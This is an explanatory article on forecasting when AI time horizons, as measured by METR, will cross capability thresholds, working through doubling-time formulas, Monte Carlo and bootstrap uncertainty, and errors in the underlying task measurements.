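# Forecasting when AI crosses a capability threshold, with uncertainty carried through the calculation

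## What does it mean to forecast when AI will cross a capability threshold?

A capability threshold forecast estimates when artificial intelligence (AI) systems will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters start with a capability measure, a number that represents how much AI systems can do, such as their score on a fixed set of test problems. They plot this number against time and look for a trend in its growth. They then choose a level that matters to them, the capability threshold, and use the trend to estimate the crossing date, the first date on which the measure reaches that level.

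People want to know when AI will cross a threshold because preparing for it takes time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, note that many leading AI developers have committed to basing their safety precautions on measured capabilities. A developer that needs a year to build a precaution would like to know whether the capability that requires it is at least a year away.

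### The time horizon

The best-known capability measure for this purpose is the time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues introduced in March 2025 at METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, times them, and then runs AI systems on the same tasks. A system that succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours has a time horizon of two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, which has a horizon of 4 minutes.

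Their paper also defines the horizon exactly. Let p(t) be the probability that a particular AI system succeeds on a task that takes a person time t, which falls as t grows. The horizon at success rate q is the value of t at which p(t) = q. So one system has many horizons, and they differ widely. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a model released in April 2026 with a horizon of 17.4 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80%. A forecast that AI will reach "a one-month horizon" is therefore incomplete without a success rate.

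A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, not to how long the system can work unattended. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The system's chance of success also isn't 50% on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

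Forecasters like time horizons because these horizons have grown exponentially, multiplying by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Forecasters usually summarize this growth by its doubling time, which is how long the horizon takes to double along the trend. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, about seven months, for leading models released between 2019 and early 2025. Malo and colleagues, who looked only at models released since 2023, found 129 days, a little over four months. At that pace the horizon grows about sevenfold in a year.

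METR no longer updates the series behind those figures, partly because the tasks became too easy for the best models. It warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on that task set. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding.

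### Which thresholds people choose

Kwa and colleagues chose a threshold of one working month, which they count as 167 working hours. One reason was an argument by Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, that a system able to outperform most knowledgeable people on month-long tasks would exceed human performance at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. The other was that new employees finish learning the job and begin to be useful after about a month, so a system with that horizon might pick up context as an employee does. Their forecast covers only software tasks, so it is much narrower than Ngo's idea.

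Other forecasters use much higher thresholds. One such threshold is 125 years of work, or 250,000 hours at 2,000 hours a year, which makes sense only as the output of a team.

Some thresholds are defined as events and don't specify a time horizon. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI progress, tracks one called Automated Coder, meaning full automation of coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define it as the point at which the leading AI company would rather give up its human programmers than give up using AI for coding. Another such threshold is 99% automation of AI research and development. To forecast these events from time horizons, forecasters have to decide how long a horizon each one requires. Lifland and colleagues say that the right horizon for Automated Coder is unclear, and that there may be no finite horizon that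 corresponds to it.

The choice of threshold can matter more than anything else in a forecast. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the apparent disagreement among forecasters to different definitions of the target. They cite a survey of AI researchers with a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. The same survey's median for the full automation of labor, which also requires that businesses put the machines to work, was 2116, 69 years later.

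### An invented case

To illustrate the calculation with made-up numbers, suppose the best AI system today has a time horizon of 10 hours, and the horizon doubles every 4 months. The threshold is 160 hours, or four 40-hour weeks, which is close to METR's working month.

The horizon doubles to 20 hours, then to 40, 80 and 160. These 4 doublings take 4 months each, so the crossing date is 16 months away.

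The general formula follows from writing the trend down. If the horizon is H now and doubles every D months, then after m months it is H × 2^(m/D). Setting this equal to the threshold T and solving for m gives

months to crossing = doubling time × log₂(threshold / current level)

where log₂ is the base-2 logarithm, the number of times 1 must double to reach a given number. Here the ratio is 160/10 = 16, log₂(16) is 4, and 4 × 4 = 16 months.

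Distant thresholds are closer in time than they look, because the time to reach a threshold grows with its logarithm. With the same starting point and doubling time, the thresholds above work out as follows.

| Threshold | Hours | Doublings remaining | Months to crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 160 | 4.0 | 16 |
| One working month | 167 | 4.1 | 16 |
| One working year | 2,000 | 7.6 | 31 |
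| 125 working years | 250,000 | 14.6 | 58 |

The 125-year threshold is about 1,500 times the one-month threshold, yet the formula puts it only 3.6 times as far away. This holds only if the doubling time stays at 4 months for nearly five years, which is a long time for any trend to continue. The same formula shows how much a change in the threshold moves the forecast date. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cuts his estimate of the horizon needed for Automated Coder, at 80% success, from 3 years to 1 year because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him. On a plain exponential with a 4-month doubling time, that revision alone brings the crossing date forward by about six months.

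Real horizons also jump when a company releases a better model. The formula gives the date when the smooth trend line reaches the threshold, so the actual crossing will fall a little before or after that date. Someone must also be able to confirm the crossing. The invented threshold is ten times the longest horizon METR considered reliable on its original task set, so nobody could have confirmed a crossing using those tasks.

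### From one date to a probability

"Sixteen months" is a poor forecast of when AI will cross a threshold, because it is almost certainly not exactly right and doesn't show how far off it might be. For example, Malo and colleagues find that the horizon reaches one working month around September 2027 if they extend the trend since 2023, but in November 2028 if they extend the trend since 2019. The dates are fourteen months apart even though they come from the same measurements and method.

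A more useful answer is the probability of crossing by a given date. A company that needs 18 months to prepare can act on "a 70% chance within 18 months" and compare it with the chance within 12. Published forecasts increasingly take this form. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

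Any such number comes from a probability distribution over possible crossing dates. The probability of crossing by a given date is the total probability on that date and all earlier dates. A percentile is the date by which crossing has a given probability, so there is a 10% chance of having crossed by the 10th percentile and a 90% chance by the 90th. The 50th percentile is the median, with crossing as likely before it as after it. Lifland and colleagues report that Kokotajlo previously gave a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029, so his median was the end of 2028. An 80% interval usually runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, which leaves a 10% chance of an earlier crossing and a 10% chance of a later one.

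The inputs to the formula are themselves uncertain. The horizon today might be 7 hours or 14, and the doubling time over the next year or two might be 3 months or 6. Monte Carlo sampling is a simple way to turn this uncertainty into a distribution of crossing dates. The forecaster states a range of plausible values for each input and how likely those values are. A computer picks one value for each input at random, puts them into the formula, records the crossing date, and repeats this thousands of times. Each set of picked values, together with its result, is a draw, and the share of draws that cross by some date is the estimated probability of crossing by that date.

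The ten draws below stand in for the computer's thousands. The values are hand-picked, and the threshold stays at 160 hours throughout.

| Draw | Current horizon (hours) | Doubling time (months) | Doublings remaining | Months to crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 21.6 |
| 4 | 12 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 13.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 22.5 |
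| 6 | 14 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 21.1 |
| 7 | 9 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 12.5 |
| 8 | 11 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 17.4 |
| 9 | 7 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 15.8 |
| 10 | 16 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 16.6 |

Seven of the ten draws cross within 18 months, so the estimated chance of crossing by then is 70%. Only draw 2 crosses within a year, so the estimated chance of that is 10%. The median is about 16.3 months, halfway between the fifth and sixth smallest results, 16.0 and 16.6. Leaving out the earliest and latest results gives a rough 80% interval of 12.5 to 21.6 months. The single answer of 16 months is near the middle of the results, but a crossing at 21 months would not be very surprising.

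Draw 6 starts ahead of the central case, with a horizon of 14 hours, but crosses the threshold five months later because its doubling time is long. The calculation produces such combinations without anyone having to think of them in advance.

The method also works when some draws never cross the threshold. Suppose progress stops for good at 100 hours in one draw out of twenty. The average crossing date then has no finite value, but the median date and the chance of crossing within 18 months are still well defined.

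Ten draws are far too few for real use, since a single different draw would move every probability by ten points. The typical random error in an estimated probability P from N draws is √(P(1 − P)/N). For a probability of 70% that is about 14 percentage points with ten draws and less than half a point with 10,000. Both Kwa and colleagues and Malo and colleagues used 10,000 repetitions, though they randomly altered or resampled their data each time and did not draw from ranges that they had stated beforehand. Kwa and colleagues ended up with a central estimate of mid-2029 for the one-month horizon and an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. (Their introduction puts the far end at mid-2031.)

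More draws reduce sampling noise, but they don't correct a wrong range or make up for an input the forecaster left out. Kwa and colleagues write that most of their uncertainty comes from possible changes in the trend and from doubt about whether results on their tasks carry over to real work, and their interval accounts for neither.

A fuller calculation has to include uncertainty in the measured current level, the doubling time, and the shape of the trend, which may speed up or flatten instead of staying exponential. It also has to treat the threshold as uncertain. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 post, argues that METR's horizons greatly overstate the length of the research tasks that AI completes inside companies such as OpenAI and Google. If so, an AI would need a benchmark horizon well above 167 hours to do a month of real research, and every forecast date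 for reaching that ability would be later.

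## How does uncertainty in a trend line become a probability of crossing by a date?

The ten draws in the previous section used values picked by hand. A forecaster who has measurements of past AI models can use them to estimate which values are plausible. They fit a trend line to the measurements, estimate how far off it could be, and draw thousands of other lines that would fit the data about as well. Each line gives one draw of the crossing date, and the forecaster calculates the probability from these draws as before.

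### Fitting the line

The forecaster plots the base-2 logarithm of each model's time horizon against its release date. On this scale, a horizon that doubles at a steady pace follows a straight line whose slope is the number of doublings per month. The doubling time is 1 divided by the slope. Kwa and colleagues and Malo and colleagues both fit the line by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the points.

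Suppose that in the invented case companies released nine models, one every 3 months over 24 months. The fitted line has a slope of 0.25 doublings a month, the same 4-month doubling time as before, and reaches 10 hours on the date of the last release. The models' typical distance from the line, called the scatter, is 0.6 doublings, or a factor of about 1.5 up or down, so a model released on that last date could easily have measured 6.6 hours or 15 hours.

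Nine scattered points can't fix the slope exactly. If the companies had happened to release slightly better or worse models, the line would have tilted. The typical size of this error is the standard error of the slope:

standard error = scatter / √(sum of squared distances of the release dates from their average)

The average release date is month 12, and the other releases lie 3, 6, 9 and 12 months to either side of it. The squared distances add up to 540, so the slope's standard error is 0.6/√540, or about 0.026 doublings a month. A slope one standard error above or below 0.25 gives a doubling time of 3.6 or 4.5 months.

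A longer record reduces this error more than a denser one. Spreading nine models evenly over 48 months would halve it, while doubling the number of models on the same nine dates would cut it by less than a third. But the older models in a longer record may belong to a slower trend.

The height of the line is uncertain too. *Statistical Inference* (2016), a set of lecture notes, works out how the errors in height and slope combine. The line is most certain at the average date of the data and less certain further from it in either direction, so a forecast relies on the line where it is least certain, beyond the data. In the invented case, its standard error is 0.2 doublings at the middle release, 0.37 at the last release and 0.65 a year after that.

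### Drawing the lines

In a least-squares fit, the error in the slope is independent of the error in the line's height at the average date. This makes it easy to draw whole lines. At the middle release the line stands at 1.25 hours, which is 7 doublings short of 160. The procedure is then:

1. Draw a slope s from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution centred on 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.026.
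2. Draw an error e for the height at the middle release, in doublings, from a normal distribution centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2.
3. Compute the crossing date of that line, in months after the last release, as (7 − e)/s − 12.
4. Repeat 10,000 times, and count the share of dates that fall before the deadline.

The 12 in the third step is the number of months from the middle release to the last one. For example, if a draw has s = 0.27 and e = −0.1, the line crosses the threshold 7.1/0.27 − 12 = 14.3 months after the last release. Steeper lines drawn this way tend to be higher at the last release, and the forecast would lose this link if the forecaster drew that level and the slope independently.

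The median crossing date is 16 months after the last release, the same as the single answer from the formula. The 80% interval runs from about 12.6 to 20.4 months. About 6% of the lines cross within 12 months.

This case can be checked without a simulation. Because the line rises, it crosses 160 hours within 12 months of the last release exactly when it is at or above 160 hours at month 12. The fitted line is at 80 hours on that date, one doubling short, with a standard error of 0.65 doublings. For the true line to have crossed, the fitted line must be at least 1/0.65, or about 1.54, standard errors too low, which has a probability of 6.2% under a normal distribution. Simulation is useful because most real forecasts have extra inputs, such as an uncertain threshold, and no such shortcut.

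These figures are calculated as if the scatter were known to be 0.6, but it has to be estimated from the gaps between nine models and the line, which is too few to determine it well. *Profile Likelihood via Optimisation and Differential Equations* (2024), which uses ordinary regression as its example, explains the standard remedy of replacing the normal distribution with Student's t distribution, whose thicker tails allow for the doubt about the scatter. In a simulation, this amounts to also drawing a new value for the scatter each time. The 80% interval then widens a little, to between 12.3 and 20.9 months, and the chance of crossing within 12 months rises from 6% to about 8%. Early crossings are in the tail of the distribution, so their probability is more sensitive to this assumption than the median is.

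### Refitting to resampled data

Drawing from a normal distribution assumes that the errors have that shape. The bootstrap avoids this assumption by reusing the data. The forecaster picks nine models at random from the original nine, putting each one back before picking the next, so some models appear more than once and others not at all. On average, a resampled set includes about six of the nine. The forecaster fits a new line to that set, records when it crosses the threshold, and repeats the process thousands of times. The spread of the recorded dates shows how much the forecast depends on which models happened to be in the data.

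Malo and colleagues apply this to the real time-horizon data. For models released since 2023, they estimate a doubling time of 129 days, with a 95% interval of 102 to 154 days. Their central date for a one-month horizon is September 2027, with a 5th percentile of April 2027 and a 95th percentile of February 2028.

That interval is narrow partly because it comes from resampling only models, which leaves out how the measured horizons depend on the tasks METR happened to use. Kwa and colleagues account for this by resampling families of related tasks, then tasks within those families, then individual attempts at each task. They recompute every model's horizon before refitting the line. Their 207-day doubling time has a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

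Each resampled set of tasks has to be used for all the models at once, because an unusually easy set raises every model's horizon, which moves the whole trend line up and barely changes its slope. In a March note on its statistical assumptions, METR (2026) describes a bootstrap that it runs independently for each model. That is enough for an interval around one model's horizon, but refitting the trend to those separate resamples would treat an error shared by all the models as independent errors.

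A bootstrap only resamples existing data, so it can't include a model unlike those already released. With nine models, its extreme results also depend heavily on one or two of them. The same limits apply to real data over short periods. In the January release that extended its task set, METR (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days, and one of 89 days since 2024, without an interval. Kwa and colleagues had only seven leading models for their own 2024–2025 trend and said they had low confidence in it for that reason.

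### The line crosses on one date and a model on another

The 6% is the chance that the trend line reaches 160 hours within a year. But people observe only the measurements of released models, and a model can measure above 160 hours while the trend line is still below it.

To find the chance that a single model crosses the threshold, the forecaster adds one step to each draw. After drawing a line, they read its height on the model's release date and add a random gap with a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings, which matches the scatter of past models. Twelve months after the last release, the line's own standard error is 0.65 doublings. The two errors are independent, so they combine to √(0.65² + 0.6²), or 0.89 doublings. The fitted line is still one doubling short, but that is now only 1.13 standard deviations, so a single model released on that date has about a 13% chance of measuring above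 160 hours.

Regression textbooks make the same distinction. *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference* (2026), for instance, has separate formulas for an interval around the fitted line and an interval for one new observation. The second interval is always wider, but a wider spread doesn't always mean a higher probability of crossing.

| Months after the last release | Chance that the line has crossed | Chance that one model released then measures above 160 hours |
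|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6% | 13% |
| 15 | 37% | 40% |
| 18 | 73% | 69% |
| 21 | 92% | 88% |
| 24 | 98% | 96% |

The trend line is probably below the threshold before month 16 and above it afterward, but individual models scatter around the line, so one could exceed the threshold before month 16 or fall short of it later.

Any release could be the first to cross the threshold, so more releases mean more chances. If a new model arrives every 3 months, there is about a 14% chance that at least one has measured above 160 hours by month 12. This is barely higher than the chance for the month-12 model alone, because the trend line puts the earlier models much further below the threshold. If three companies each release a model at month 12, and the models' gaps from the line are independent, the chance is a little over 25%. All of these estimates come from the same nine models and the same fitted line.

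A forecast should therefore specify whether it is about the trend line crossing the threshold or the first model crossing it. Kwa and colleagues say their 80% interval is for the release date of an AI that can do month-long tasks, but they calculate it by extending fitted lines. Malo and colleagues also give crossing dates for lines. A company worried about the first model with a dangerous capability would want the probability that a model has crossed, which in the near term can be several times higher than the probability that the line has.

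### Why late dates stretch further than early ones

The 80% interval in the invented case is lopsided, starting 3.4 months before the median and ending 4.4 months after it. The 95% interval, from 11.1 to 23.3 months, is even more lopsided.

The division in step 3 of the procedure makes the uncertainty in the crossing date lopsided, because the uncertain slope is in the denominator. With the height held fixed, a slope two standard errors above 0.25 brings the crossing forward from 16 months to 11.2, a change of 4.8 months. A slope two standard errors below 0.25 pushes it back to 23.3, a change of 7.3 months. As the slope approaches zero, the time to crossing grows without limit.

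Published intervals don't always show this skew. A doubling time is 1 divided by a slope, and METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 extends 24 days below the estimate and 30 days above. But the 2025 interval from Kwa and colleagues extends 41 days below and 33 above, and the intervals for crossing dates from Malo and colleagues are symmetric to the nearest month. The shape of a bootstrap distribution depends on the particular data, and division adds only mild skew when the slope is about ten standard errors above zero, as it is in the invented case.

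The crossing date becomes much more uncertain with less data. Suppose the forecaster considers only the last three models relevant and fits the line to those. The line still has a slope of 0.25, a level of 10 hours at the last release, and a scatter of 0.6. But the three releases span just 6 months, so the standard error of the slope is 0.14, more than five times as large as in the fit to all the models. The median time to crossing is still 16 months, but the 80% interval runs from about 8 months to about 66, and the chance that the line crosses within 12 months is 32%.

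In about 4% of these draws the slope is zero or negative, so the line never reaches the threshold. When the slope is negative, the formula returns a crossing date in the past, which a careless program counts as an early crossing. The program should record any draw with a zero or negative slope as "never" and keep it in the total.

Finding where a fitted line reaches a given level is called inverse regression. It is also used to calibrate instruments, for example to infer the amount of plutonium in a sample from the heat it gives off. *A Statistical Perspective on Inverse and Inverse Regression Problems* (2017) reviews the results. The obvious estimate, the distance to the level divided by the fitted slope, has an infinite mean squared error, and the statistician Williams advised giving confidence limits instead of a single number. But if the data can't clearly distinguish the slope from zero,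 the confidence set for the date isn't a finite interval, and in the worst case it includes every possible date.

The mean crossing date is also a poor summary, because a few draws with slopes near zero can distort it. In the three-model case, about one draw in 17,000 has a slope between 0 and 0.0001 doublings a month, which puts the crossing at least 4,000 years away. One such draw adds at least 4.8 months to the mean of 10,000 draws, so two forecasters running the same program could get quite different means but nearly the same median. With all nine models, the mean is about 16.3 months, close enough to the median that either works.

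### When the expected wait is infinite

Inputs other than the slope can also cause this. It happens whenever growth depends on a quantity with a critical value, below which the event never happens, and the forecaster can't rule out that the quantity is only just above that value.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. Progress depends on r, the ratio of the gains from extra research effort to the rate at which new ideas get harder to find. If r is greater than 1, each improvement brings the next one sooner on average, and capability in the model reaches infinity at a finite time, which the paper calls the explosion. By then, capability has passed every finite threshold. If r is 1 or less, the explosion never happens.

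In the simplest version of the model, the wait is inversely proportional to r − 1. With a starting doubling time of 4.5 months, the wait is about 17 months at the central value of r = 1.386, more than five years at r = 1.1, and more than fifty years at r = 1.01.

Li and colleagues represent the uncertainty in r with a distribution matched to a published estimate whose 90% interval runs from 0.727 to 2.094. This distribution gives a 74% chance that r exceeds 1. When it does, the median wait is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than 5 years and a 7.4% chance of waiting more than 10. The chance of waiting longer than a given time continues to fall by about half each time that time doubles. Waits of 5 to 10 years therefore add about half a year to the average, as do waits of 10 to 20 years and each further doubling. The average wait is infinite, even though the explosion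 is certain to happen whenever r exceeds 1.

The long tail comes from not knowing r. When Li and colleagues fix r at 1.386 and let only the timing of individual discoveries vary at random, very long waits become exponentially rare. They say that their distribution for r is illustrative and that their results aren't forecasts of real AI development. Regardless of their particular numbers, if the range for a growth input includes its critical value, the forecast should give a median, some percentiles and the chance of never crossing, and leave out the mean.

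Someone quoting such a result can easily leave out the condition "given that r exceeds 1." The same distribution gives a 26% chance that the explosion never happens. The chance of an explosion within 17.3 months is therefore half of 74%, or 37%, and the chance of one within 5 years is about 63%.

### How many draws are enough

A second run of the same program gives a slightly different probability. By the formula for random error in the previous section, a 6% chance estimated from 10,000 draws is typically off by √(0.06 × 0.94/10,000), or 0.24 percentage points. The true figure is 6.2%, so most runs will give an answer between 5.8% and 6.5%. Cutting the error to 0.1 points would take about 56,000 draws, because halving the error takes four times as many.

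Estimating a small probability takes more draws. If the chance of crossing is 0.1%, only about 10 of 10,000 draws will cross, and the count will typically be off by 3, or nearly a third. Percentiles also have sampling error, but it is small for the nine-model line, whose 90th percentile date, 20.4 months, moves by only about two days from run to run.

Other choices change the answer much more. In the invented case, estimating the scatter instead of assuming it moved the 12-month probability from 6% to 8%, and asking about a released model instead of the line moved it to 13%. Both changes are many times larger than 0.24 points, and neither would have shown up from running a million draws. Assuming a straight line can change the answer more than either. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, fits four different curves to METR's measurements about equally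 well and finds that their forecasts differ widely.

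## How uncertain are the capability measurements themselves?

METR estimates a model's time horizon from the model's passes and failures on a limited set of tasks, and the estimate for a leading model can easily be wrong by a factor of two. The calculations so far have left out this uncertainty by treating each horizon as a known point on the plot.

### How METR estimates a horizon

The suite METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks, and the longest take a person up to 30 hours. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of several people's times on successful attempts, which is less sensitive to one very slow person than an ordinary average is. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR has no valid set of measured times for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead. Each AI attempts each task several times, typically eight, and a program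 scores every attempt as pass or fail.

METR fits one curve to each AI's results. The logistic curve gives the probability that the AI passes a task that takes a person time t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fitting program looks for the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, and gives each task in a large family less weight. At t = h the probability is exactly one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p(t) to 0.8 and solving for t gives

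80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

An AI with a 50% horizon of 10 hours has an 80% horizon of 2.5 hours if β is 1, but only 1 hour if β is 0.6. The fit for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a β of about 0.6.

Because a single β shapes the whole curve, results on easy tasks affect the estimate for hard ones. With a 10-hour horizon, a β of 1 implies that the AI fails a one-minute task about once in 600 attempts, and a β of 0.6 about once in 47. If an AI sometimes fails trivial tasks, the fitted curve has to be shallow, so it takes longer to fall to 50%. METR tested this in its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions by changing every Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a pass. This lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9.

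### Too few tasks to settle the curve

METR believes the biggest source of uncertainty is which tasks are in the suite. Its 95% intervals, which come from resampling the tasks, often extend a factor of two in both directions. They are wider for the best models, because those models fail so few tasks that the data barely limit how high the time horizon could be. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

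Repeating attempts at the same task doesn't reduce the uncertainty much. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts by one AI at one task would be all passes or all failures. The actual share is 83%. METR therefore learns much less from eight attempts at one task than from single attempts at eight different tasks, and only 31 of its tasks take 8 hours or more.

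A few tasks can change a model's measured horizon substantially. About 15% of the suite is public, so METR recomputed the horizons without those tasks. Most 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from five machine-learning research tasks, each rated at eight hours. Opus 4.6 passed one of them on every attempt, whereas Opus 4.5 had always failed it. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate.

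The horizon estimates also depend on the shape of the curve. METR tried curves that allow more failures on easy tasks, a version with one β for all AIs, and several methods that assume no formula. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR also removed one task family at a time and checked how well each method predicted the missing results. The logistic curve with a shared β did best, but several others came close.

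METR also found a mistake in its program, which until March 2026 penalized steep curves and so made every fitted curve too shallow. Fixing this lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

The logistic method copes well with a shortage of hard tasks, at least in simulation. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulated tests of steadily improving AIs in which a limited budget forced the tester to leave out the hardest tasks. The logistic estimate still showed on time that the AIs had crossed a threshold of roughly two weeks, while a weighted score of the kind common in safety testing showed it late or never. But the simulated AIs followed a logistic curve exactly, so the simulation can't show what happens when the curve is wrong.

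### Noise in the human times

The task lengths on the curve's horizontal axis are also uncertain. METR compared different people's times on the same task and found that about 80% of individual times fall within a factor of 3 of the task's true length. The factor is 4 for expert estimates. The lengths of the longest tasks are mostly estimates, since METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more.

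Noise of this kind probably inflates the horizons of the best models. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose length METR overestimated, so an AI that passes them looks more capable than it is. To estimate the size of the effect, METR added extra noise to the recorded times, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. With the usual logistic curve, this reduced the Opus 4.6 horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR roughly estimates a 30% reduction for frontier models, though it can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%. A simpler adjustment, capping all task lengths at 8 hours, reduced recent horizons by 10–15%.

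The 30% may be too large. METR's extrapolation assumes that a recorded time is the true time with noise added, as when one person does a task unusually slowly. When the time is an expert's best guess, the true times can instead be scattered around the guess. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that adding noise produces the same rising pattern in both cases, but that the extrapolation overcorrects in the second. Zhao shows this for a different quantity, which depends on how often two attempts at a task both succeed, but the same reasoning applies to the horizon.

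The human time a task takes also depends on who does it. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's human sample is small and biased. In an experiment on METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, and that AI performance was consistent with the contractors' times. A month of an experienced maintainer's work could therefore correspond to 5 to 18 months in METR's units. With a 4-month doubling time, a forecast that treated the two as equal would be wrong by 9 to 17 months.

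These figures describe the suite that METR replaced in November. On the new suite, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a work week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. Paying several people to do week-long or month-long tasks is expensive, so noise in the human times is unlikely to become a smaller problem.

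### Equal multiples are not equal steps

A trend in time horizons treats every doubling as the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating from the data how hard tasks of each length are for AIs. They fitted one smooth curve, shared by all 26 AIs they studied, that converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AIs. METR's logistic model assumes this curve is a straight line when time is on a logarithmic scale. Nguyen and Fithian found it close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AIs. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

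To check that the bend wasn't an accident of the fit, they divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted their models on four groups, and predicted the AIs' results on the fifth, rotating through all five. They judged the predictions on 12 measures, combining four scoring rules with three ways of weighting the tasks. Both models beat the shared-β logistic curve on all 12. Much of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual AIs the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

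*BRIDGE* (2026) estimates task difficulty from AI results on METR's suites. It fits a straight line to difficulty against the logarithm of human time, and the line accounts for 81% of the variation. Both results can be true, because a line can fit well overall even if the relationship is flat over part of the range.

The flat stretch is well below today's best horizons, so it has little effect on their current level. It does affect a trend fitted through older models, and it suggests there may be similar stretches at longer horizons. Nobody knows the shape of the curve between 30 hours, where the old suite ends, and the 160 hours of the invented case. If the curve is flat there, the measured horizon will rise quickly with little real progress, and if it is steep, the horizon will appear to stall.

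### From measurement error to months

An error in the current level changes the number of doublings remaining, so it converts directly into time:

shift in crossing date = doubling time × log₂(size of the error as a factor)

With a 4-month doubling time, the errors above come to the following.

| Possible error in the current horizon | Shift in the crossing date |
|---|---|
| Factor of 2 either way (choice of tasks) | 4 months earlier or later |
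| 20% too high (the penalty METR removed) | 1.3 months later |
| 30% too high (noise in human times) | 2 months later |
| 60% too high (upper end for that noise) | 5.3 months later |
| 35% too high (shape of the curve) | 2.5 months later |
| 40% too high (public tasks, Opus 4.6 only) | 3 months later |

"30% too high" means the true horizon is 30% below the measured one. The shifts shouldn't be added up, because the corrections overlap. Once METR had corrected the Opus 4.6 horizon for noise, four curves gave results between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, so correcting for the curve as well would change little. Even the tenfold overstatement that *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* finds in 80% horizons shifts the forecast date by only about a year.

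These shifts apply when the whole trend line moves. In the invented example with nine models, if only the newest model's measured horizon were twice its true value, correcting it would delay the crossing by 3.2 months instead of 4.

If the measured horizons of all AIs are too high by the same percentage, the slope of the trend is still correct, and correcting the error delays every forecast crossing by the same amount. If the error grows with capability, the fitted line is too steep, and the delay is longer for more distant thresholds. Suppose that the newest horizon in the invented case is 30% too high. The table compares the delay if all nine horizons are 30% too high with the delay if the oldest is correct and the error grows steadily over the 24 months.

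| Threshold (hours) | Delay if the error is common to all | Delay if the error grows |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 2.1 months | 3.8 months |
| 2,000 | 2.1 months | 5.1 months |
| 250,000 | 2.1 months | 7.7 months |

When METR enlarged and corrected its task suite in January 2026, the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while that of GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the set of AIs was mostly the same. The shorter doubling time makes a forecast about 4.5 months earlier over four doublings, and about 17 months earlier over the 14.6 doublings to 250,000 hours.

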